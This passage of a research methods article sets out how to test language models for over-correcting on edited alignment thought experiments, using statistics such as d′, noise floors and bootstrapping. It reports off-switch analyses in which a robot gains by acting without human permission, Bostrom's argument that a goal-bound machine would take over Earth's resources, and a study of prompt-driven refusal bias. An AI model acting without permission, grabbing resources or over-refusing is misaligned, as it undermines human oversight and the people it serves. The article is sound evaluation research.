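| Robot 60% sure, human errs 10% of the time | 2 | 5 | Defer |
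| Robot 80% sure, human errs 10% of the time | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| Robot 95% sure, human errs 10% of the time | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| Robot certain, human errs 10% of the time | 10 | 9 | Act |

The last four rows follow a simple rule when the stakes are equal. The robot should defer unless its confidence in its plan exceeds the human's reliability, which is 90% here. Raising the robot's confidence from 60% to 80% keeps it below that threshold and leaves the verdict alone, but raising it to 95% reverses the verdict.

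An edit that describes the human in words can also produce a tie by accident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives the human separate probabilities of judging good and bad plans correctly. Suppose the edited text says she approves every request without reading it. She then never stops a plan, good or bad, so deferring is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting. A writer who expected her carelessness to reverse the verdict would have put the wrong answer in the key.

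### The paperclip maximiser

Someone designing edits to the paperclip maximiser has to list its premises in words, because there is no agreed formula for it. The conclusion that the machine would turn the Earth into paperclip factories depends on the machine being extremely capable, having the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and having no other goal that would hold it back. Swapping paperclips for staples weakens none of these premises, so the verdict stays the same.

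The safest reversing edit is to remove the capability. An ordinary factory controller that can only change the speed of one conveyor belt will not take over the planet, whatever its goal. A below-threshold edit can cap the goal at a number too high to matter. At about a gram each, 10³⁰ paperclips would weigh more than a hundred times as much as the Earth, so a machine with that target would still try to get all the material it could.

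Even a much lower limit, such as exactly one million paperclips, does not reverse the verdict, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014). A million paperclips weigh about a tonne, so making them should require little of the planet, but the machine can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, have false memories, or have hallucinated the whole production run. If it cares only about reaching the target, any further check that makes success slightly more probable is worth more to it than stopping. It would keep building equipment to count and recount, which would put the Earth at risk. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome infrastructure profusion, and a summary of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists it as one of three "malignant" failures.

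The argument is that if the machine's current chance of being wrong is *d*, stopping is worth 1 − *d* and checking again is worth slightly more, as long as checking uses up nothing the machine cares about. Most objections are to that condition or to the assumption that further checks can keep helping.

One reply is to add a deadline. If the goal is a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the machine does after midnight can affect whether it met the goal, so it has no reason to keep building. Another reply is to make the quota a million every year. A machine that seized the Earth to recount this year's paperclips might provoke people into fighting back, which would endanger next year's. After thousands of recounts, that danger would be larger than the remaining chance of a mistake. Both replies are persuasive, but they apply to different goals from the one in the edit, which has neither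 a deadline nor an annual quota.

Another reply is that checking might stop on its own, because after some point each new check could only confirm what the machine already believes. That would be enough if the machine's doubt eventually reached zero, but Bostrom's argument would still apply if the doubt only became very small. A machine with several goals is a different case, because any time and material it spent on recounting would be unavailable for its other goals. People face the same tradeoff.

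*Superintelligence 12*, a post written for a reading group on the book, lists how to specify limited goals, such as making ten paperclips, as a subject for further research. Changing the goal to "exactly one million" paperclips is therefore a poor choice for a scored edit that is meant to reverse the verdict. Scoring "the danger disappears" as correct would penalize a model that knows Bostrom's argument, while scoring "the danger remains" as correct would penalize one with a reasonable objection. The item can still be useful if the question is what follows from Bostrom's argument about verification, which has a definite answer.

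### Matching the edits

The types of edit need to look alike as well as be labelled correctly, or a model can tell them apart by appearance. If every reversing edit is a long sentence about probability at the end of the prompt, and every inert edit changes a colour in the first line, a model can do well by reacting to late sentences that contain numbers.

The edits should be as alike as possible in everything except relevance. The base version of Newcomb's problem might mention that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who make each choice and that the boxes stand on a table 99 centimetres high. Changing the accuracy to 50% reverses the evidential verdict, while changing the height to 50 centimetres has no effect on it. Both edits replace the same two digits, and if the two sentences are adjacent and swap places in half of the copies, their position doesn't show which edit matters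 either. Two further versions can change the accuracy to 90% and the height to 90 centimetres, neither of which reverses the verdict.

Prominence is harder to equalise than length, because a reader pays more attention to a predictor's record than to a table. It helps to include inert edits that look as though they undermine the argument. Lewis gives several when he removes the inessential features of Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction or form any belief about the player, since a computer could run the predictive process and signal a machine to pay out the money.

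An edited version could therefore say that the predictor makes the prediction an hour after the choice, using only a brain scan from the day before, and that the player receives the million if the scan points to one box. This edit changes neither theory's verdict, though it looks significant, provided that the accuracy stays at 99%. The choice still carries the same evidence and still has no effect on the scan. A model that ignores the height of the table but reverses its verdict here is over-correcting, and the red box edit would not have revealed this error.

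Gardner and colleagues, who proposed contrast sets, also recommend keeping edits small so that each edited item retains the wording and quirks of the original. They want the people who know the subject best to write the edits, and they recommend recording in advance which feature each edit targets so that researchers can sort errors by type. For a thought experiment, the record would include the premise and whether the edit changes it.

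They also advise against consulting a model while writing, beyond a few trial items, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses. A designer studying over-correction who keeps only the inert edits that one model got wrong will measure a high false-alarm rate for that model and learn little about any other.

Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their ten datasets, and a thousand edits took about a week of one person's time. Items about decision theory will take longer because each needs a calculation. In the dataset closest in difficulty, each edit required a new grammatical analysis and took 15 minutes on average.

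### Edits that change two things

A small edit can change a premise that the writer had not thought about. Suppose the writer wants to add an irrelevant number to Newcomb's problem and gives the weight of the opaque box instead of the height of the table. A million dollars in cash is heavy, so the weight is evidence of what the box contains, and the player no longer has to rely on the predictor.

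Some versions of Newcomb's problem include clauses only to block such complications. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests assuming that the $1,000 box bursts into flames if the player leaves it behind, so that nobody else can collect it, and that the predictor never plays with the same person twice. Deleting the second clause, though it might look harmless, can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. If the player expects to play again, taking one box now could lead to a more favorable prediction next time.

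The off-switch game is more fragile because its result depends on assumptions barely mentioned in the story. One is that asking the human loses nothing. With an infallible human and a plan that is 60% likely to be good, deferring beats acting by 4 in expected utility, so a delay that loses less than 4 doesn't change the verdict. In Neth's hotel example the lead is only 0.5, so moving the human to another time zone just to add colour may cause enough delay to reverse the verdict.

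Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it and find that a robot may do best by sometimes acting without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational. In their example a human wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

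| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, because she can't see which code she is approving. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Old code can do little damage, so the assistant can safely act on what it knows, and the human can infer from a question that the code is new.

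Adding "the robot has read a report that the human hasn't seen" to an off-switch item could reverse the verdict, and it is hard to guess whether the change will make the robot defer more or less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human *more* information makes the assistant defer less, so the verdict has to be worked out again whenever an edit changes what either of them knows.

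A change in wording can also change the result. Neth distinguishes deferring, where Rob carries out whatever Alice decides, from listening, where Rob hears the answer and then chooses. If Alice errs 2% of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever Alice says. "The robot asks the human" and "the robot lets the human decide" therefore describe different options, though they may look like paraphrases.

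It also matters whose beliefs an edit changes. The robot's best choice depends on how reliable it believes the human to be. If an edit makes the human drunk but gives the robot no way of knowing this, the robot's calculation stays the same, although an observer might well want it to act differently. Whoever writes the question has to specify which point of view to answer from.

The verdict in the paperclip case looks harder to reverse, but changing the product can also change the goal readers have in mind. A machine that maximises the number of vaccine doses is as dangerous as one that maximises paperclips. Many readers, though, will take its goal to be protecting people from disease, which requires people to be alive.

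A practical safeguard is to give someone the edited version without the base and ask them to list every premise they find and what each implies. If their list differs from the writer's own in more than one place, the edit has changed too much.

### Who labels the items, and how

A short calculation gives the correct label for most of the numerical items. It does not show when the text describes a different problem from the one in the formula, so people also have to read the finished items.

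Experts should label each version without knowing what the writer intended. An expert who is told "this is the inert edit" will tend to look for reasons why it is inert. An expert who sees an odd detail in a famous case may also suspect a trick, as a model may, so the set should include unaltered versions. Each expert would work out the verdict under the named theory and write down the premise it rests on before comparing notes with the others.

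Cooper and colleagues followed much of this procedure for their conceptual benchmarks. A second expert independently validated every DTBench question that has a correct answer. For a different benchmark, based on human ratings of argument strength, four to six raters each scored about 50 arguments on their own and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Ratings made before the discussion show how much experts agree without influencing each other, and the discussion can uncover a misreading that several of them share.

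Language models can help check edits at scale, and the results in mathematics are good. For *FaithformBench* (2026), a model altered 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning to try to make each one invalid. Three other models judged, on average, that 97.8% of the edits had worked, and human checkers agreed with one of those judges 95.9% of the time. Using model judges is riskier for thought experiments, because a judge that over-corrects would label inert edits as reversing and so introduce into the answer key the same error the test is meant to detect.

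If 2% of the edits labeled inert actually reverse the verdict, a model that reasons perfectly will have a false-alarm rate of 2%. This error matters little when models fail a third of the items, but it could account for all of a strong model's measured false alarms.

Once the labels are settled, a different group of people should take the test. Gardner and colleagues did this on four of their datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. On three of the four, people scored at most 3 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On the fourth, a reading-comprehension set, people's scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 and the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4, so some of the model's drop may have come from the edited questions being harder or less clear.

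### Contested verdicts and "it depends"

Experts will sometimes disagree for good reasons, as they do about the million paperclips. The simplest policy is to discard such items. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which tests models on school mathematics with changed names and reformatted numbers, discards any pair in which the edit introduced an ambiguity. Little is lost when the edit only turns "60%" into "60 percent". With thought experiments, the same policy would remove many of the edits that bear most directly on the argument, leaving mostly changes to irrelevant details such as the height of a table.

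Some contested items become usable when the question is conditional, such as what follows under causal decision theory or what follows if Bostrom is right about verification. Others can go in a separate, unscored set, like the attitude questions in DTBench. A third option is to grade the argument instead of the verdict. Epoch AI describes the benchmark of rated arguments as covering fields where the final answer is often disputed but experts can still judge the quality of a particular argument. Under this approach, a model that said the million-paperclip machine was safe would get credit for explaining why verification would end, but none for pointing out that the number had changed.

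"It depends" is the correct answer when the text leaves out a quantity that decides the verdict. If the large prize is $1,001 and the item doesn't give the predictor's accuracy, a good answer is that the evidential verdict depends on whether the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. "It depends on your decision theory" would be wrong if the question had already named one, and "it depends on how the player feels about money" would overlook the main issue, the predictor's accuracy. The answer key should therefore list the missing quantity and, where possible, the value at which the verdict changes. Ties need their own answer option, since a robot that is certain of its plan and faces an infallible human does equally well by acting or deferring.

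On items with a definite verdict, "it depends" has to count as an error. A model that recommends one box in the base version and becomes noncommittal when the table is lower has abandoned a correct verdict because of an inert edit, even though it never recommended both boxes. Some of the *unedited* cases should also lack a necessary detail, so that "it depends" doesn't become a safe response to anything unfamiliar. One such case could combine Nozick's own wording with a $1,001 prize, because "almost certainly" could mean 99% or 99.99%, and the evidential verdict is different for each.

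## How is over-correction measured and told apart from noise?

Measuring over-correction requires both the hit rate (how often a model changes its verdict after a reversing edit) and the false-alarm rate (how often it does so after an inert edit). If model A changes its verdict after 90% of reversing edits and model B after only 60%, A scores higher on a test made only of reversing edits. But if A also changes its verdict after 70% of inert edits and B after only 10%, B is much better at telling which edits matter.

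### Combining the two rates

The simplest combined score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, h − f, which is 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B. It is zero for any model that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit, whether it does so always, never or at random.

This difference also moves when a model merely becomes readier to change its verdict. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates that readiness from the ability to tell edits apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate its main quantities:

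d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Similarly, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

In this theory, each edit gives the model some amount of evidence that the verdict should change. Edits that reverse the conclusion give more evidence on average than edits that don't, but the amounts overlap, and the model changes its verdict whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. It is negative when the model is biased toward changing its verdict and positive when it is biased toward keeping it.

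| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, h | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| h − f | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | −0.90 | 0.51 |

Suppose a new prompt makes B as ready to change its verdict as A, but no better at telling edits apart. B's d′ stays at 1.53 and its c falls to −0.90, which gives a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.55. A test that used only reversing edits would show B's score rising from 60% to 95%, and the prompt would look very successful.

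Prompts work mostly this way in at least one other domain. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same formulas to 13 models deciding whether to refuse a request. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that told the model to answer and 0.30 under prompts that told it to refuse, and c was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. The effect on d′ was smaller and varied from model to model.

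A single accuracy figure can hide opposite kinds of error. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

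Dong and colleagues also found that some models prefer the word "No", which looks like caution when "Yes" means acting. They detected this by rewording the question so that "No" meant acting. A Newcomb test needs a similar safeguard, because if the canonical verdict is always one box, a model that leans towards taking both boxes will seem to over-correct. The test should also include questions about what causal decision theory recommends. The canonical verdict is then both boxes, so an over-correcting model would switch to one box.

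These measures have limits that matter most for strong models. If a model never changes its verdict after an inert edit, f is 0 and z(f) is infinite. The usual remedy is a log-linear correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also apply. It adds 0.5 to the number of changed verdicts and 1 to the number of items. A perfect model then gets a d′ of about 4.1 on a test with 25 edits of each kind and about 5.9 on one with 300, so d′ values near the ceiling partly reflect the size of the test. When every model has a hit rate close to 1, differences in d′ come only from false alarms, as *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for a memory task.

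The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of edit. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption failed for every model it tested on telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When the assumption fails, a change in readiness alone can shift d′. Researchers should therefore always publish h and f, with a separate false-alarm rate for below-threshold edits, and use d′ and c to help interpret them.

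### Scoring whole groups of answers

The two rates also limit the joint score. Suppose each group has an original, one reversing edit and one inert edit, and the model gets all the originals right. The joint score can't exceed the smaller of h and 1 − f, because a group counts only if the model gets both edits right. It also can't fall below h − f, because the model gets 1 − h of the reversing edits and f of the inert ones wrong, so at most (1 − h) + f of the groups contain an error. Model A must therefore score between 0.20 and 0.30, and model B between 0.50 and 0.60.

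The false-alarm rate should include only cases where the model answered the original correctly, because otherwise it can count wrong answers that don't reflect a change of verdict. For example, a model might answer "both boxes" to every question about Newcomb's problem. Under evidential decision theory, it gets every reversing edit right and every inert edit wrong, just like a model that always over-corrects, even though it never changes its answer. It also gets the original wrong, so its answers are excluded from the rate.

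In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reword factual and mathematical questions and calculate separately how often correct answers become wrong and how often wrong answers become correct.

Under this rule, random variation in answers can be mistaken for over-correction. Suppose a model gives the canonical verdict 80% of the time, whatever the edit. Among the cases where it got the original right, it will get 20% of the inert versions wrong. That looks like a 20% false-alarm rate, but the model would also get 20% of those original questions wrong if asked them again.

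### How much change comes from noise

A false-alarm rate means little until researchers compare it with the noise floor, the rate at which the model's verdict changes when no fact has changed. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can matter. The researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They chose questions where gender has no bearing on the answer, so the swap was an inert edit. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, which on its own suggests that the model is sensitive to gender.

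The researchers then kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence of each question, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference of 0.8 percentage points between this and the gender swap could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference of 1.4 points is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04), but it is far smaller than the full 7.4%.

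#### Matching the size of the edit

Paraphrases make a fair comparison only if they change about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions about what care a patient needs. For one question, about 6% of the answers changed when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and 14% changed when they altered 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavily rewritten passage could therefore hide a real effect, and a long edit could seem to have an effect it doesn't have if the paraphrase changes only one word.

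They therefore measured the share of tokens that each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they kept the closest paraphrase that did not exceed the target. The matching worked for 98% of the gender edits in their second experiment but for few of the long edits, which sometimes added more words than the original contained.

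For a thought experiment, the matching paraphrase can change a single word. If the inert edit lowers the table from 99 centimetres to 50, the paraphrase might say that the boxes "rest" on the table instead of "stand" on it.

#### Testing the difference in pairs

Answers change more easily on some questions than on others, so Yang and colleagues compared the effects of the edit and the paraphrase on the same question. For measures with a numeric score for each question, they subtracted the change after the paraphrase from the change after the edit and tested whether the average difference was above zero.

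A change rate is a single number for the whole test, so testing it requires another method, the *bootstrap*. The researchers drew a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculated both change rates on that draw. They repeated this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the edit caused no more changes than the paraphrase did.

They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence models' treatment advice. The reanalysis covered two Llama models, three questions, five measures and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. After correcting for the number of tests, they found an effect larger than that of the paraphrases in only 5 of 120. All five involved colourful language and the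 smaller model.

The method can detect a real effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no detectable effect on answers to the same question. A test of over-correction can likewise use edits that reverse the conclusion to check that the model responds to changes that matter.

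The null results don't prove that gender has no influence. A hundred patient descriptions are too few to reveal small effects, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would raise the noise floor. Faghih and colleagues used strict automatic filters on their paraphrases, but their annotators agreed that the two versions meant exactly the same thing in only 92–98% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

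#### Why counting changed answers misses some effects

An edit can make a model much less confident without changing its answer. If the probability of one box falls from 95% to 60%, one box is still the most likely answer, so a count of changed answers doesn't include this shift. *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, one of the measures Yang and colleagues use, compares the probabilities of all the answers before and after the edit. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

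In simulations with effects of known size, the probability-based measures detected moderate effects that the counts almost always missed. The gap was widest when the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. This matters for famous thought experiments because a strong model may give the standard verdict almost every time.

The direction of the shift matters too, because over-correction moves a model away from the canonical verdict. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, the swap changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But it shifted the model's scores in a consistent direction, making the model less likely to classify the female versions as professors.

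Answer probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and the probability of the next word is weak evidence of the verdict in a long written answer. Repeated sampling is a reasonable substitute. If a model takes one box in 19 of 20 answers to the original and 12 of 20 after the box turns red, the majority verdict is the same, but the share of answers supporting it has fallen by 35 percentage points.

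#### Two noise floors

Repeating a question measures the randomness in a model's answers, but not how much the answers change when the question is reworded. Yang and colleagues compared answers to each MedPerturb edit with repeated answers to the unchanged text. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit caused more variation than repetition did. Twelve of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 effects to two, but a study that relied on repetition alone would probably have reported many effects that were only reactions to new wording.

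Noise floors also differ between datasets, so researchers can't reuse one from an earlier study. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked six language models to classify reports of political violence in Cameroon and Nigeria. Neutral edits, which give the noise floor, changed 12.2% of the classifications for Cameroon and 4.4% for Nigeria. Inserting the word "unprovoked" changed 16.7% for Cameroon and 21.1% for Nigeria. Only the result for Nigeria is clearly above its noise floor, although the two "unprovoked" figures are similar.

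### Telling reversal from random change

Average accuracy is a poor measure of both noise and over-correction, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) altered the logical relations in reasoning problems, for example by moving a blue book from the right of a yellow one to the left. They used a solver to find alterations that left the final answer unchanged. The model therefore had to account for a changed fact and still reach the original answer, as it must after an inert edit to a thought experiment.

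On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, Google's Gemma 3 27B switched between right and wrong on 16% of the edited problems (11 of 68) after one such edit. Six became right and five became wrong, and overall accuracy moved only from 81.2% to 82.1%. After two edits, 27% of the problems that allowed a second edit had switched, and overall accuracy was still 82.1%.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases that changed no facts. Across 13 models and four datasets, accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but rewording changed whether the model was right on as many as 23% of questions. They turned off random sampling, so these changes came from the wording.

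Counting only the answers that go from right to wrong can overstate how much an edit lowers accuracy. In *Fragile Reasoning*, changing names and number formats turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 29–45% of cases, depending on the model, and changing number formats did more damage than changing names. But the study doesn't count wrong answers that became right, so its figures alone don't show how much the edits lowered accuracy and how much they only changed which questions the models got wrong.

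Over-correction should lower a model's accuracy after edits that leave the correct answer unchanged and raise it after edits that reverse the answer. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern when Thatikonda and colleagues made single edits to FOLIO problems. Its accuracy rose by about 4 points when the correct answer stayed the same and fell by 23 points when it changed. The model still gave the original answer after 28% of the answer-changing edits. These results are signs of recall errors and noise, but the problems are not famous cases, so the model had little reason to suspect a trick.

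#### The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient, φ, summarises how answers before an edit relate to answers after it. Suppose a test has two possible verdicts, X and Y. Let XX be the share of cases where the model answers X both times, XY the share where it moves from X to Y, and so on. Then:

φ = (XX × YY − XY × YX) / √(X before × Y before × X after × Y after)

φ is 1 if the model kept every verdict, −1 if it reversed every one, and 0 if its answers after the edit are unrelated to those before it.

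Consider a test where the canonical verdict is one box in half the cases and both boxes in the other half, and a model that answers all the originals correctly. If inert edits then reverse the same share of each verdict, φ equals 1 minus twice that share:

| Share of verdicts reversed after inert edits | φ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | The model keeps every verdict |
| 15% | 0.70 | Noise or occasional over-correction |
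| 50% | 0 | The new answers are unrelated to the old ones |
| 80% | −0.60 | Systematic reversal |
| 100% | −1 | The model reverses every verdict |

Random answering moves φ towards zero, and φ would fall far below zero only by chance in a small sample. A clearly negative φ is therefore strong evidence of systematic reversal. Mutual information, which MedPerturb uses, can't be used to detect this reversal because it has the same value in the first and last rows.

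A model that over-corrects can still have a positive φ. One that treats 15% of inert edits as tricks gets the same 0.70 as one whose answers change at random 15% of the time, so the comparison with paraphrases is still necessary. φ is also undefined if the model gives the same verdict to every original, because the formula then divides by zero. Yang and colleagues found φ useless for a question that one model answered "yes" 99% of the time.

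### Making the same edit to an unfamiliar case

A false-alarm rate well above the noise floor still has two possible explanations. The model may suspect a trick because it recognises a famous puzzle with a detail changed, or irrelevant details may distract it in any problem. Also testing the model on an unfamiliar case with the same structure can separate the two. No published study appears to have used this control on alignment thought experiments, so what follows is a proposal.

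Newcomb's problem can be retold as a new story with the same numbers. A shipping company used a questionnaire to predict whether each captain would claim a $1,000 fuel refund. It has already paid $1 million to each captain it expected not to claim, and nothing to the others. The prediction is right for 99% of the captains who claim and 99% of those who don't. One captain now has to decide whether to claim. Not claiming corresponds to taking one box, and evidential decision theory recommends both for the same reason.

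Each edit to the famous case then gets a counterpart in the new one. If the opaque box turns red, so does the refund form. Both cases also need paraphrases of matching size. The results can be combined as follows, where n is the noise floor:

excess for the famous case = (f − n in the famous case) − (f − n in the unfamiliar case)

The table shows three patterns that a model could produce.

| Explanation | Famous case: inert edit / paraphrase | Unfamiliar case: inert edit / paraphrase | Excess for the famous case |
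|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a trick | 30% / 5% | 6% / 5% | 24 points |
| Distraction by any irrelevant detail | 30% / 5% | 29% / 5% | 1 point |
| Noise | 30% / 29% | 28% / 28% | 1 point |

All three models have the same false-alarm rate on the famous case. Only the first responds as if the edit were a trick, because it reverses its verdict on an edited version of a familiar puzzle but not on a new puzzle with the same edit.

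The control depends on the new case being unfamiliar, but a strong model may recognise that the captain faces Newcomb's problem. Researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the story resembles a known puzzle, and analyse the recognised cases separately. They should also use several stories, because any single story might have peculiarities that affect the result.

The new case also has to be about as easy as the old one. If a model usually gets the captain's original problem wrong, an edit has few correct verdicts to overturn. Adding reversing edits to both cases helps. A model that always takes one box in the captain's case would have a low false-alarm rate there, but its failure to switch when the questionnaire's accuracy falls to 50% would show that it was not following the argument.

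The edit might also disrupt the model's memory of the famous case. A model that knows the answer only from the usual wording might guess when the wording changes. Paraphrases should disrupt this memory about as much as inert edits do, so subtracting the noise floor removes most of the effect. If the remaining reversals occur only in the famous case, they are good evidence of suspicion, though an explanation that mentions the edit would strengthen that evidence.

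### How many pairs are enough?

A *pair* is an original and one edited version of it. The table shows 95% intervals for three possible results, assuming that every pair comes from a different base case. In the last row, a third of the cases that change after the inert edit also change after the paraphrase.

| Result | 30 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of inert edits change the verdict | 7.7% to 38.6% | 15.6% to 25.0% |
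| No inert edit changes the verdict | 0% to 9.5% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 15% change after inert edits, 10% after paraphrases | About −9 to 19 points | About 1 to 9 points |

Thirty pairs can't separate a modest false-alarm rate from noise. In Muki and Owolabi's results, for example, a word that changed 20% of 30 classifications had an interval of 7.7% to 38.6%, which includes their noise floor of 12.2%. The noise floor is also uncertain, and they estimate it at between 6.3% and 20.8%.

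The last row also shows why it helps to test both edits on the same cases. With 300 separate cases for each kind of edit, the interval would run from slightly below zero to about 10 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

The intervals in that row rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough at 30 pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends methods designed for small samples.

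#### Repeated answers are not new cases

Ten answers to each of 30 pairs give less precision than one answer to each of 300 pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated sampling reduces only prediction noise.

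Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much asking each question repeatedly reduces the variance of a model's score, for a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer each time, is a poor shortcut. A model that takes one box 51% of the time would then always take one box, and a trivial rewording could make it always take both. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting.

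#### Grouping errors by base case

Results from edits to the same thought experiment are not independent. A model that distrusts any altered version of Newcomb's problem may fail all ten inert edits to it, but those failures are weak evidence about how it handles the off-switch game. Miller calculated standard errors for several existing benchmarks with and without grouping related questions, and on one reading test grouping made the standard error three times as large.

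A standard approximation shows what this means for famous cases. If each base case has *m* pairs and results within a case have correlation *r*, then *n* pairs carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If results for pairs from the same base case have a correlation of 0.3, 300 pairs spread evenly over 30 base cases give about as much information as 81 independent pairs. If all 300 come evenly from Newcomb's problem, the off-switch game and the paperclip maximiser, they give about as much as 10. A test on those three cases can show how a model treats them, but not how it treats famous thought experiments in general.

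One way to account for this is to have the bootstrap resample whole base cases, so that a draw includes either all the edits to Newcomb's problem or none. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples groups of related questions in this way. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a statistical model that gives each group of questions its own baseline. Neither method can make up for having only three base cases.

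One way to check the whole procedure is to run it where there is no effect to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. In a test of over-correction, researchers could collect two sets of answers to the original thought experiments, label one set "edited", and run the analysis. If the analysis reports over-correction in more than about 5% of such trials, the intervals are too narrow.

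### Grading the reason as well as the verdict

A model's stated reason can help show why its answer changed. Suppose a model switches to taking both boxes when the opaque box is changed to red. If it writes that the colour must be a trick, that is evidence of over-correction. If it miscalculates the expected value of taking one box and never mentions the colour, an arithmetic slip is more likely.

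Reasons also matter when the verdict is correct. After the predictor's accuracy drops to 50%, a model should say that the choice no longer provides evidence about whether the million is in the box. If it takes both boxes because "this is not the standard version", its verdict is right, but the same reasoning would give the wrong verdict in the red box case. A grader can award one mark for the verdict and another for naming the premise that the edit changed or left intact, then calculate the joint score with and without the second mark.

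A model's explanation is not a reliable record of what caused its answer. Muki and Owolabi examined cases where an inserted word or phrase changed a model's classification. The four general-purpose models rewrote their explanations in 81–98% of these cases but cited the inserted words in only 8–18%. These were small models, and larger ones may differ, but the result shows that an edit can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. So although an explicit mention of a trick is useful evidence of over-correction, the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

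Grading a model's reasoning can reveal problems that its accuracy doesn't show. Thatikonda and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash assess Qwen3-4B's reasoning on a small set of law-school admission problems. After three edits that kept the answer the same, the share of responses whose final answer followed from the reasoning fell from 88% to 63%. The model's accuracy on the full set fell only from 85% to 83%.

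A grader who knows that an edit is inert may be too suspicious of an innocent explanation, so it helps to split the grading between two graders. One person or model can extract the verdict from the response alone, as the automated judge in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study did without ever seeing the prompt. Another can then compare the stated reason with the premise the test's designers recorded in advance. Human graders should check a sample of any model's grades, particularly on inert edits.

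## Do models see tricks that are not there, and do warnings make it worse?

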